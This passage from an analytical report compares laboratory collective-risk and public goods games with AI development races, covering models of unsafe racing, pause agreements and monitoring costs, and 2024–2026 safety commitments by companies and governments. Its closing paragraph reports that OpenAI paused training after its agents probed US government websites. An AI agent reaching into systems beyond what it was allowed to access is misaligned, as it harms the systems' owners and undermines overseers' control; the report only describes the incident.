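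People may also treat each decision as a new request to give, which was one possible reading of Duffy and colleagues' results. Gallier and colleagues can't rule this out because they did not include a version with five decisions and no information about the others.

The game may also have been too short for the ratchet to show a benefit. By round five, players who made one decision per round gave three times as much with a ratchet as without one. If contributions had continued at those levels, the total with the ratchet would have been higher after one more round. But players who knew that the game was longer would also have known that their first contribution committed them for longer, and might have started even lower.

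Contributing more often may help less in the standard collective-risk game, which already splits the fair share of 20 euros over ten rounds. Hilbe and colleagues' simulations suggest that further rounds still help at intermediate risks. Small steps also protect players better in Gallier and colleagues' game than in the standard game, because a contribution of 20 tokens produces 40 tokens of benefit for the group even if everyone then stops contributing.

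### Which results come from collective-risk games

Ratchets and frequent decisions had their largest effects in ordinary public goods games, where every contribution does some good and players cannot lose everything by missing a target. The experiments with a final threshold tested only interim targets, which had small or uncertain effects on final success.

| Stage design | How it could change behaviour | Result | Game used |
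|---|---|---|---|
| One interim target with a chance of partial losses (2011 experiment) | Gives the group a reason to be on course by halfway | Earlier payments, no clear change in final success | Collective-risk dilemma with separate spending money |
| Interim targets with a risk of early total loss (Freytag and colleagues) | Makes early payments decisive | Some effects, but no guarantee of reaching targets | Collective-risk dilemma in which contributions also earn a return |
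| Four interim targets with constant or rising losses (Milinski and Innocenti) | Makes falling behind costly for everyone | Brief rises in payments, about the same final success | Collective-risk dilemma |
| Ratchet on each player's contributions (Gallier and Sturm) | Stops players from backsliding, but raises the cost of starting high | Cooperation fell from 40% to 20–22% | Ordinary public goods game, no threshold or total loss |
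| Ratchet with a binding common minimum (Alt and colleagues) | Ensures that nobody starts below the agreed level | 49% cooperation, compared with 25% for a ratchet alone | Ordinary public goods game, no threshold or total loss |
| Ratchet with a non-binding common minimum (Alt and colleagues) | Suggests a starting level | 34% cooperation, not significantly above a ratchet alone | Ordinary public goods game, no threshold or total loss |
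| Five decisions per round instead of one (Gallier and colleagues) | Lets players test one another at a lower cost | Contributions rose from 31.5 to 59.5 tokens | Ordinary public goods game, no threshold or total loss |
| Five decisions per round with a ratchet (Gallier and colleagues) | Combines cheap tests with a minimum that cannot fall | 58.4 tokens, about the same as without the ratchet | Ordinary public goods game, no threshold or total loss |

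## Whether AI development is the same kind of game

Developers of advanced AI face part of the same problem as the six players in the 2008 game. A catastrophe could harm them all, precautions are costly, and each would prefer that the others take the precautions. But a player who gives nothing only keeps their own money, whereas a developer that skips precautions may also overtake its more careful rivals.

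| Feature | Collective-risk game | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution | Money | Safety work, or progress that a developer gives up |
| Amount needed | A known total, in most versions | No agreed total |
| Last date | A fixed round, or a die throw with known odds | Unknown, and closer the faster developers work |
| Withdrawal | Impossible | A developer can end a pause at any time |
| Gain from not contributing | The money saved | The cost saved, and possibly a lead over rivals |

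### What carries over from the laboratory

Safety work resembles a payment in the game more closely than restraint does. What researchers learn this year about controlling AI systems is still useful next year, so it builds up like money in the common account. Restraint alone doesn't build up, because a developer that pauses for eleven months, does no safety work and then races has only postponed the danger. Pausing for 18 months doesn't bring a country closer to a total that would make it safe, in the way that paying 18 of their 20 euros brings a player close to finishing.

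The lack of a known threshold matters even more. Late payment, near misses and players' readiness to make up for one another's shortfalls all depend on a total that everybody knows. So do interim targets, since 60 euros is a useful milestone only because it is half of 120. Barrett and Dannenberg's finding that cooperation fails unless players know the threshold quite precisely probably does apply to AI development. This is discouraging, since estimates of how much safety work advanced AI needs are unlikely to be that precise.

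The deadline is also different, because round ten arrives whatever the players do, while developers' own speed helps determine when the most advanced systems arrive. The arguments that a known deadline causes delay, or that it gets groups to finish, therefore don't apply directly. The uncertain deadlines in Brussels are a closer match, but those players knew the odds of the die and that 20 units each would be enough.

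In the game, players cannot take back money they have paid, but those who have held back can still pay later. The reverse is true in AI development, where a developer can end its restraint tomorrow but cannot easily give up a capability it has already built. A pause is therefore a weaker signal than an early payment, because it is little evidence that the developer will still be holding back a month later.

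In the 2008 game, a player at high risk can sensibly pay extra to cover for free-riders, but an AI developer that slows down further to make up for a reckless rival increases that rival's lead.

The games without a threshold are probably a better guide to AI development. In them, people gave less when others gave less, frequent decisions limited what they could lose by testing one another, and a common minimum worked when it was binding. But no player could win by getting ahead, which is what makes AI development a race.

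### Skipping precautions to win a prize

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race in which developers gain speed by ignoring safety. Two developers must each complete a number of steps, and the first to finish wins a prize of 10,000. In each round, a developer that plays safe pays 1 unit for precautions and completes one step, while one that plays unsafe pays nothing and completes one and a half. They also share 4 units of income per round in proportion to their speed. A developer that always plays unsafe may suffer a setback and lose everything. Playing unsafe half the time halves this risk.

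If the race is 100 steps long, the prize is worth 100 units per step, so the income along the way hardly matters. If we ignore that income, the developers earn the following on average per round.

| Risk of a setback | Each developer, both safe | Unsafe developer against a safe one | Each developer, both unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 120 | 60 |
| 60% | 50 | 60 | 30 |
| 90% | 50 | 15 | 7.5 |

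At a 20 percent risk, two unsafe developers do better than two safe ones because they finish sooner. At 60 percent, both would be better off if both played safe, but either could earn more by playing unsafe against a safe rival. At 90 percent, the setback is so likely that playing unsafe against a safe rival no longer earns more.

Han and colleagues use an evolutionary model to find which behaviour spreads, comparing safe and unsafe developers when each is equally likely to meet either type. A safe developer earns 25 per round, and an unsafe one earns 112.5 multiplied by the chance of avoiding a setback. These payoffs are equal when the risk of a setback is 78 percent. Developers as a group do better by playing safe at any risk above 33 percent, so between 33 and 78 percent, unsafe play spreads even though it leaves them worse off. This range grows with more than two developers, because one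 unsafe developer is enough to take the prize.

The model also includes a conditional cooperator that plays safe in the first round and then copies its rival. This strategy does little good in a short race because an unsafe rival gains half a step in round one, both developers then move at the same speed, and the rival wins the whole prize.

In a race of a million steps, the same prize is worth only a hundredth of a unit per step, so the income from each round determines which strategy earns more. An unsafe developer earns 2.4 units a round against a rival that stays safe, but only 2 against one that copies it. The copying developer also earns about 2, instead of the 0.6 it would earn by staying safe. If nobody detects unsafe play, unconditional safety spreads only when the risk is above about 64 percent, while conditional cooperation spreads whenever it is above 25 percent.

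In the long race, two safe developers each earn 1 unit per round, while two unsafe ones each earn 2 if they avoid a setback. Both would do better playing unsafe whenever the risk of a setback is below 50 percent. Between 25 and 50 percent, conditional cooperation keeps them playing safe, which lowers their earnings. Han and colleagues conclude that policy in a long race may need to encourage risk-taking.

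This conclusion is fragile because the payoff formula ignores the copying developer's risk of a setback, even though that developer plays unsafe from the second round onwards. If it faced the same risk as its rival, the 25 percent boundary would rise to 50 percent, and in the scenario where nobody detects unsafe play, there would be no case for encouraging risk. The calculation also counts only what developers earn, so it leaves out harm to anyone outside the race.

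A distant finish helps here because it spreads the prize over more rounds. If the prize grew in proportion to the length of the race, the temptation would be the same in a million-step race as in a short one. In Hilbe and colleagues' simulations, extra rounds help instead by letting players respond to one another.

### Agreements that developers can refuse

In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) extend the short race by letting each developer offer to play safe in every round. The agreement takes effect only if both offer. A developer that breaks the agreement loses speed as a punishment. One that never made an offer faces no punishment, but developers willing to commit will play unsafe against it.

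The earnings in the short race show why such an agreement can work. Two developers that agree earn 50 each per round. If one refuses, both play unsafe. At a 60 percent risk, this lowers their earnings to 30 each, but at a 20 percent risk it raises them to 60. Developers can therefore accept the agreement when the risk is high and refuse it when the risk is low, without a regulator who knows the true risk.

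Refusing to join was much more attractive in Del Ponte and colleagues' experiment, where players who stayed out still benefited from the restraint of those who joined. The race agreement works more like Lippert and Tremewan's vote, because nobody has to stay safe while the other side races.

The punishment in the simulations is severe. In one version, it cuts a violator's speed from 1.5 steps a round to 0.5, half the speed of a safe developer. If punishing slows the other developer by 0.3 steps, that developer still moves at 0.7, faster than the violator. If it slows the punisher by a full step, the punisher stands still, and some developers that promise safety and cheat can survive. An outside institution avoids this problem because it isn't in the race. When the institution slows the violator by only half a step, to the speed of a safe developer, the agreement does less to reduce unsafe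 play.

These results assume that somebody can tell when a developer is breaking its promise and can slow that developer down. A regulator might manage both if the developers are companies under one government. Between rival states, both are among the hardest parts of any agreement.

### People in a race of unknown length

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested a similar race with people recruited online. Each participant ran a company and competed with one other person. In each round, a safe choice moved the company forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved it one and a half steps and earned more. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth 2 pounds, and players who tied split the prize.

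Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, which wiped out all their earnings from the race. The risk rose with the share of rounds in which they had played unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. The instructions gave the average length as ten rounds, but it was actually nine.

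The main analysis covers 338 people and their choices from round two onwards.

| Maximum risk of a setback | Participants | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64% |
| 60% | 105 | 56% |
| 90% | 136 | 56% |

Fernández Domingos and Han predicted in advance that people would play safe more often at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent, but participants did not. A separate test of people's willingness to gamble also failed to predict how they would play. People played unsafely more often at 10 percent, but the researchers added that version later, and about 69 percent of its participants were from South Africa, compared with 23 percent of those in the 60 percent version. The difference may therefore reflect who took part as well as the risk.

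The rules help explain why the maximum risk mattered so little. In a nine-round race against somebody who always plays safe, a player who also always plays safe ties and earns 59 units, while a player who plays unsafe once wins by half a step. Even when the maximum risk is 90 percent, one unsafe choice in nine carries only a 10 percent risk of a setback, so the player who makes it earns about 99 units on average. A very small lead is worth a lot, as in the short race that Han and colleagues modelled.

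When Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other explanations after the fact, they found that people were more likely to play unsafe if their opponent had just done so. Among players who had just played safe in an even race, the odds of playing unsafe next were nearly twice as high if the opponent had just played unsafe. But this may be because some pairs were more reckless than others. In the analysis planned in advance, which allows for differences between pairs, the odds were only about a third higher, and the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.057).

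The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players had played safe, a player's odds of playing unsafe were about a third higher for each step they were behind (p = 0.048). This result is no longer significant if the analysis leaves out players' first-round choices. After players had played unsafe themselves, the estimate reverses, and those further ahead were more likely to play unsafe again. The experiment therefore does not establish that falling behind makes people reckless, though it may.

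Every race had a hidden length, so the experiment did not test the effect of a known last round. If the last round were known, a player could play safe until then and take the lead when the opponent had no time to respond. A hidden end removes that opportunity, but it gives players a reason to get ahead by round five and stay there, so it might only make unsafe play happen earlier.

The experiment also has no shared loss. A setback hurts only the player who suffers it, and players who lose keep the money they earned along the way. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how people compete for a lead than of what they do when one player's recklessness could ruin everyone.

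### When a shared disaster makes restraint pay

A race looks less attractive if a catastrophe would destroy the winner along with everybody else. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that two states might then pause out of self-interest. The paper considers artificial superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all economically relevant work. Each state chooses once between pausing, which the paper treats as fully safe, and racing, which carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe.

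A simplified version shows how the argument depends on the harm of a catastrophe relative to the value of winning. Suppose two states are equally capable, and winning safely is worth 1 and losing is worth 0. A state that races always beats one that pauses, and each racing state adds a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning, worth 0.5. If only one races, its expected payoff is 0.85 minus 15 percent of the harm from a catastrophe. Racing is then worse than pausing if a catastrophe is more than about 2.3 times as bad as winning is good.

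That makes a mutual pause stable, but a mutual race also remains stable until the cost reaches about 2.8. Between these values, each state would pause if it trusted the other to pause too, which is much like the problem in the 2008 game at high risk. Above 2.8, a state would pause even if its rival raced, because a second racing state would make catastrophe more likely.

If a second racing state added no risk, a state with a racing rival would face the same risk of catastrophe whether it raced or paused. It would then race for the chance of winning, however bad a catastrophe would be. The case for pausing alone therefore depends on whether one more developer increases the risk, as well as on how bad a catastrophe would be.

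Roussel and colleagues also find a case in which the leading state pauses and the weaker one races, hoping to overtake it. States are most likely to race against each other when they are nearly equal, and a pause is easier to sustain when winning brings a smaller advantage. Roussel and colleagues cite open letters and opinion polls as signs that people increasingly fear losing control of AI, but these are weak evidence of what governments would give up to prevent that loss of control. The model also cannot show how long a pause would last, because each state chooses only once.

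*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time. Each firm's capabilities raise its own profits and lower its rival's. A safety threshold, representing progress in safety research and society's readiness, rises at a steady rate. There is no risk while both firms stay at or below the threshold. Once either exceeds it, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits. Fudenberg and Koh call it pacing when the firms advance no faster than safety allows.

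Suppose that profits grow by 10 percent a year if both firms race, and that safety advances at half the firms' top speed. Pacing then lets profits grow by 5 percent a year without risk. If the yearly chance of disaster above the threshold is constant, the firms are jointly better off pacing when that chance exceeds about 5 percent.

Each firm might still prefer to pull ahead. Fudenberg and Koh find that only racing is an equilibrium when the risk is low. At intermediate risks, both racing and pacing are equilibria, so the outcome depends on what the firms expect of each other. At high risks, pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing is not. Faster safety progress and greater patience favour pacing, but racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can advance.

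The threshold in this model is a moving limit that each firm must avoid crossing, not a total that the firms must reach together. The model assumes that both firms always know where the limit is, which is doubtful for AI. In the model, the firms can also see each other's progress. If new capabilities stay hidden for a while, pacing is harder to sustain, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival reacts.

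### How long a mutual pause can hold

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) examines how that reaction time changes during a pause. In its scenario, a leading country and a follower both stop improving their AI for 36 months but continue safety research and keep acquiring chips. Their computing power doubles every six months, but their research capacity doubles only every year because additional chips bring diminishing returns.

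The follower starts six months behind. If it secretly resumed work at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up with the halted leader. Early on, about four-fifths of its progress would come from absorbing what the leader already knows, but it would have less to absorb as the gap closed. If both countries complied for a year first, the follower would have more chips and would need only 8.61 months. After two years of compliance, it would need 5.74. The visible gap would be unchanged, but the leader would have less than half as much time to discover cheating and restart.

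Gan then assigns a value to each outcome. Before the cost of monitoring, a country gets 2.5 if both comply, 1 if both race and 3.2 if it cheats and the other responds too late. A country that is caught in time ends up in a race, so cheating is no longer worthwhile if the chance of being caught in time is at least 32 percent. The shorter the catch-up time, the more monitoring is needed to reach that chance. Each country gains 1.5 by cooperating instead of racing, so it will refuse monitoring that costs it more than that.

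| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Cost of enough monitoring, per country | Gain from cooperating, before that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 months | 0.86 | 1.50 |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 1.01 | 1.50 |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 1.20 | 1.50 |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 1.46 | 1.50 |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 1.80 | 1.50 |

The cost of monitoring reaches 1.50 when the catch-up time falls to 6.89 months, 18.9 months into the pause. After that, monitoring could still deter cheating, but the countries would rather race than bear the cost. Each month of compliance in Gan's pause raises the cost of protecting the next, unlike in the 2008 game, where payments get easier to justify as they add up.

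A 32 percent chance of discovery makes cheating unprofitable on average, but it is low for an agreement about a possible catastrophe, because a country that cheats anyway would go undetected about two times in three. Raising the chance to 50 percent would cost each country 1.56 even at the start, slightly more than it gains from the whole agreement. In this example, a government could not justify the cost of being fairly sure of catching a cheat.

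### What moves the date

Gan varies the terms of the agreement and the similarity of the rivals.

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Cannot start |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
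| Follower has the leader's computing power but is still six months behind | Cannot start |
| Rivals are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |

The figure of 31.8 months for cheaper monitoring marks the point when only 4.2 months of the pause remain, which is as long as a follower that cheated would need to catch up. From then on, the planned restart comes before cheating can succeed, so Gan's calculation no longer applies. The figure therefore does not mean that the pause collapses at 31.8 months.

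Matched safety research helps in a different way, by making cooperation more valuable. In Gan's simulation of a 36-month pause, the research cuts the risk of catastrophe by about a third, from 2.3 to 1.6 percent. Applying the same proportional cut to the risk assumed in the agreement game raises the value of cooperating from 2.5 to 2.6, so cheating becomes less tempting and both countries will pay more for monitoring. Like a payment in the collective-risk game, safety work contributes to a common good, but no amount of it completes the task.

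Near-equal rivals have much less time. A follower with as much computing power as the leader relies on its own research, which doesn't slow as the gap closes, and catches up in 4.4 months. At the original monitoring cost, an agreement doesn't work at any date. If monitoring costs half as much, an agreement can at least begin.

### When an agreement also starts too early

The leader's threat to restart deters cheating only if the leader would carry it out. In the main example, a race carries a 40 percent risk of catastrophe, and the leader would rather race than let a cheating follower win. But in the scenario behind Gan's simulation, the risk is 80 percent if both countries race from the start. A leader that discovered cheating there would do better to keep waiting, even though it would lose its position. The follower could foresee this, so no amount of monitoring would deter it from cheating.

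Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less deadly, so the leader's threat becomes believable after 6.1 months. At the original monitoring cost, an agreement can then hold until month 10.4, but something else would have to make the countries comply for the first six months. If the full-speed risk of catastrophe from the leader's own development is only 25 percent, rather than 75 percent as in the scenario, the threat is believable immediately, but there is so little to gain from cooperating that the agreement can hold only until month 0.1. More danger therefore doesn't always make an agreement easier, whereas a higher risk of loss generally does in the collective-risk game.

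These months are not forecasts. Gan chose the national values and the cost of monitoring for illustration, and took several other figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. The main example fixes the time available to catch a cheating leader at 12 months. If that time shrinks too, the last workable date can fall from month 18.9 to month 12.4. The model also assumes that overtaking the halted leader is decisive. In the simulation, a follower that cheats from the start and goes unanswered for 36 months overtakes the leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still develops the most advanced AI first. Cheating therefore gives the follower no decisive advantage if only finishing first matters.

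The benefit of a pause also depends on what happens afterwards. A 24-month mutual pause cuts the risk of catastrophe to 7 percent if the first country to finish can end the danger from the other, but the risk is 79 percent if the other country's development continues.

Gan's pause is not a threshold contribution game, because the countries are not contributing towards a total and 18.9 months of restraint does not guarantee safety as reaching 120 euros does in the experiments. Month 18.9 is when one particular bargain stops being worthwhile. Laboratory findings about how people approach a deadline therefore cannot show how governments would behave as that month approached.

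However, unlike a euro contributed in the 2008 game, a month of slowing down AI development can help or harm depending on when it comes. Gan simulated a leading country that slows down alone under a monthly limit on risk. The limit holds it back mainly near the end, when its systems are most capable. This lowers the risk from the leader's own systems from 75 to 65 percent, but raises the global risk from 80 to 97 percent because the follower catches up while both countries have dangerous systems. Limiting the leader throughout to a small, constant share of computing power for research instead lowers the global risk to 57 percent.

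A fixed inspection rule has a similar weakness. Suppose the agreement requires inspectors to discover cheating within 12 months, because the follower would need that long to overtake the leader if it cheated at the start. If the follower cheats after a year of compliance, inspectors could discover it ten months later and still meet the rule, but the follower would have overtaken the leader more than a month before the discovery. Gan suggests that a long pause would need a detection standard that tightens over time, an earlier restart, or other safeguards.

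## Commitments with dates and stages in AI development

No country has made the agreement that Gan's inspectors enforce. The commitments that governments and AI companies have made require much less, and most have no inspectors. They can still be compared with the experiments by looking at what each party owes, when it is due, who checks, what happens if a party fails to deliver, and whether anyone can undo the commitment.

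| Commitment | What is due | By when | Who checks | What follows a miss | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | A published safety framework | Paris summit, February 2025 | Outside groups, unofficially | Bad publicity | Companies can rewrite their frameworks |
| Call for red lines, September 2025 | An international agreement on banned uses and behaviours of AI | End of 2026 | Nobody yet | Nothing, because the date binds no government | Depends on the agreement |
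| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Controls on sensitive uses of AI | December 2027 and August 2028 | National regulators | Fines | Legislators can move the dates again |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Stronger safeguards for more capable models | When models become capable enough | Mainly Anthropic | Nothing enforceable | Anthropic can revise the policy |
| Amodei's first step, September 2026 | Outside evaluators inside the company | First of three steps | The evaluators | Nothing enforceable | The company can end their access |
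| White House accord, September 2026 | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | No binding date | The auditor | Nothing enforceable | Companies can withdraw |
| US-China AI dialogue, September 2026 | A further exchange and a channel for reporting incidents | November 2026 for the exchange | The two governments | Nothing enforceable | Either side can stop |

### What companies delivered after Seoul

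At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, signed voluntary commitments. According to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company would publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris. In it, the company would explain how it assesses severe risks, which risks it would consider intolerable and what it would do about them.

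The Paris summit began on 10 February 2025. A few weeks later, ten of the sixteen had published a framework, judging by the list in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Some of the ten may have come out after the deadline, and xAI's was only a draft. IBM and Samsung had published related documents. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists no framework for the other four: Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI.

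The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, applied a stricter test nine days after the deadline. It found that only six of the sixteen companies had publicly fulfilled every part of the commitment. It gave six companies an F and gave Anthropic the highest grade, a B-.

METR's August 2024 report covered three companies' frameworks, and its March 2025 report covered twelve, including two from companies that had signed later. In December 2025, METR still listed the same twelve. This pattern looks like the bargaining experiments in which agreements clustered near the deadline. In both cases, nobody knows how many would have acted without a deadline, and the companies may also have been copying rivals or preparing for new laws.

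Publishing a framework only weakly resembles a collective-risk dilemma. A company's framework is complete whether or not others publish, so no single company determines whether the others succeed, and none wastes money by going first. Publishing also costs little and doesn't let a rival overtake. A deadline may be enough to get companies to complete this kind of task, but that is poor evidence that it would get them to show restraint.

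The Seoul text also contains a far more demanding promise. If a company can't keep a model's risks below its thresholds, it must not develop or deploy the model. But each company sets its own thresholds and may change its approach if it publicly explains why. METR found that eight of the twelve frameworks set conditions for halting deployment and seven for halting development. According to *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), vague wording makes it hard to tell whether companies have kept their commitments. A company that adopted the best practices of all its peers would score only 54 percent, three times the median.

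Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports expert reviewers' finding that, by July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause near danger thresholds. In 2025, all four were among the seven companies with conditions for halting development.

The players in Del Ponte and colleagues' game also wrote their own pledges, and most kept them by promising very little. But those pledges were numbers that anyone could check, and players could change them only every three rounds. An AI company can rewrite its framework at any time, and outsiders may struggle to tell what it had promised.

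In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), reviewers grade companies on safety. Anthropic again came first overall, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, players graded one another, which raised their targets and pledges more clearly than their contributions. Those grades didn't affect earnings, but a company could lose customers or staff because of a bad safety grade, so safety grades might have more influence.

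### A deadline that campaigners set for governments

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* asks governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what nobody may do with AI, and to enforce those limits. Campaigners launched it in September 2025, and more than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have signed it.

The campaign also suggested milestones. Governments could endorse some first red lines at a summit in India in February 2026, and a UN meeting in Geneva in July could produce a fuller list. The milestone for the end of 2026 is either a UN resolution inviting negotiations or a joint statement by willing governments launching them. This last milestone is less ambitious than the campaign's main demand, and governments could reach it without binding themselves to anything.

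In late November 2026, an enforceable agreement still looked far off. At the UN Security Council in September, the United States had opposed a global regulatory body, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). The next UN meeting in the Geneva series is in May 2027, according to dpa-AFX's *At UN Summit UN Chief Calls For Far-reaching, Worldwide Controls On AI*. Secretary-General António Guterres has called for a global framework within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). That year would end about eleven months after the campaign's deadline.

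Governments have already missed a deadline in talks on one of the campaign's examples, weapons that kill without meaningful human control. Guterres wanted them to start negotiating an agreement by 2026. On 21 November, they instead gave themselves until 2028 to work on a possible accord, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

This resembles the two-period game in which players who miss the target extend the deadline, except that in the game both players want to reach the target eventually and lose money by waiting. Activists accuse Russia and the United States of blocking stronger rules on autonomous weapons, and a government that doesn't want those rules loses nothing when the talks take longer.

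Red lines could still help when the threshold is unknown. Governments can understand a ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons without knowing how much safety work would be enough. The campaign describes red lines as the lowest common denominator on which states can agree. This is much like Schmidt and Ockenfels's common minimum, which worked best when it was binding. The experimenters could enforce that minimum automatically, but states would need inspectors, and the least willing government could reduce the minimum to nothing. The campaign also leaves scientists and diplomats to choose the specific red lines in later talks.

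### When legislators move the date

The EU AI Act imposes duties on providers of AI systems that it classes as high-risk, such as software that employers use to select job applicants. These duties were to start in August 2026 for most such systems and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An amendment postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The National Law Review reported that the amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, less than a week before the first original deadline.

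In the two-period game with an extension, the player who pays on time ends up worse off than the one who waits. Similarly, a company that was ready for the August 2026 deadline spent its money up to sixteen months earlier than it had to, while rivals that waited got more time. If companies now expect another delay, some may wait again.

But in the game, the players who have to pay also decide whether to extend the deadline. Here, legislators decided, so a company that waited risked not getting an extension. Legislators may also have good reasons for a delay, such as giving regulators time to prepare, so a single extension doesn't show that the new dates will slip too.

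These duties are the only commitments in the table that come with fines. They restrain AI development less than they may appear to, because they govern particular uses of AI and don't stop a developer from training a more capable model.

### The pledge that Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has stages but no fixed dates. The version that METR described in March 2025 required Anthropic to strengthen its safeguards when a model reached a given capability level, and it set conditions for halting development. Under such a rule, a developer can't postpone its safeguards until just before a deadline, because its own progress determines when they are due. But it can be tempted to judge that a model has not reached the next level.

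In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor.

This condition is somewhat like conditional cooperation because it makes Anthropic's actions depend on its rivals, but it depends on who is ahead rather than on whether others are contributing. If two equally advanced developers both followed it, neither would have to pause, even if each would have been willing to pause if the other did. A promise to pause whenever named rivals also pause would avoid this problem, provided each developer could check what the others were doing.

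A ratchet would have stopped Anthropic from weakening its policy, but it might also lead companies to promise less at first. In Gallier and Sturm's experiment, players contributed less at the start when they could not reduce their contributions later. The comparison is loose because those players paid from the first period, while a promise to pause can require almost nothing of a company for years, until one of its models becomes dangerous enough for the promise to apply.

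Competition is a plausible reason for the change, but one company's revision isn't enough to show that it was the cause. Reviewers found similar changes at other companies, but these are weaker evidence than they seem because the companies watch one another and may be following the same example.

### A first step and a White House accord

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed three steps for slowing AI development: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed to the first step on its own and that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, pledged to match it.

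This is close to the two-round game of Hilbe and colleagues, in which one player contributes first and a conditional cooperator follows. But both contributions in that game are the same size, whereas here the later steps require much larger sacrifices. A company that admits evaluators gives up some secrecy and staff time, while one that agrees to a slower pace could lose its lead. A company willing to take only small steps and one prepared to slow down would both let evaluators in, so admitting them doesn't show whether a company would slow down.

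Companies that agree to slow down will need someone who can check whether they have, and evaluators already inside those companies could also do part of that job.

On 29 September, Donald Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit reported that it is voluntary and has no legal force. Alt and colleagues tested the nearest experimental equivalent, a non-binding minimum. Cooperation started high but fell as players saw others ignoring the minimum. Good compliance by the six companies in the first few months would therefore be only weak evidence that the accord will last.

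The analogy fails because those players had to decide how much to give in every period. A company appoints an auditor or a board committee once and has to act again to remove it, so compliance may last longer than it did in the laboratory. Compliance also requires less sacrifice, since a company can have both an auditor and a committee and still develop AI as fast as before.

### Talks between the United States and China

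In September 2026, Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China's foreign ministry also gave November as the month of the next exchange (The Straits Times, *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*).

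Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. In Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, says the two leaders agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes. It is unclear whether officials also held a separate session of the dialogue, or whether the leaders' own talks were the promised exchange.

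The state of the incident channel is also unclear. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) notes that Bessent did not say whether it was operating when he set out plans for the dialogue on 10 November. In The Straits Times, the investor Stephen Wu asks what would count as an incident and who would be at each end of the line. A deadline for talks is easy to meet if the parties have not specified what the talks must produce.

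Talking without enforcement seemed to help in Tavoni and colleagues' experiment, where players made non-binding pledges towards a known total and then saw what everyone paid. The United States and China have no such total, and an incident channel would tell each government only what the other chose to report. It might stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it would do little to expose the kind of secret cheating in Gan's model.

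The dialogue could also be one of Schelling's small practice bargains. In The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent says he expects the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, a modest next step. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, the leaders had another chance to meet in Miami in December. Agreement on restraint seems less likely. Bessent also said that the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, and Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution considers an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

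### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI slowed down in 2026 without any agreement. In August, it paused some of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28, according to its later post *Path to Astra*. The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models after its agents probed US government websites. The company said it would resume once it was confident additional safeguards were in place.

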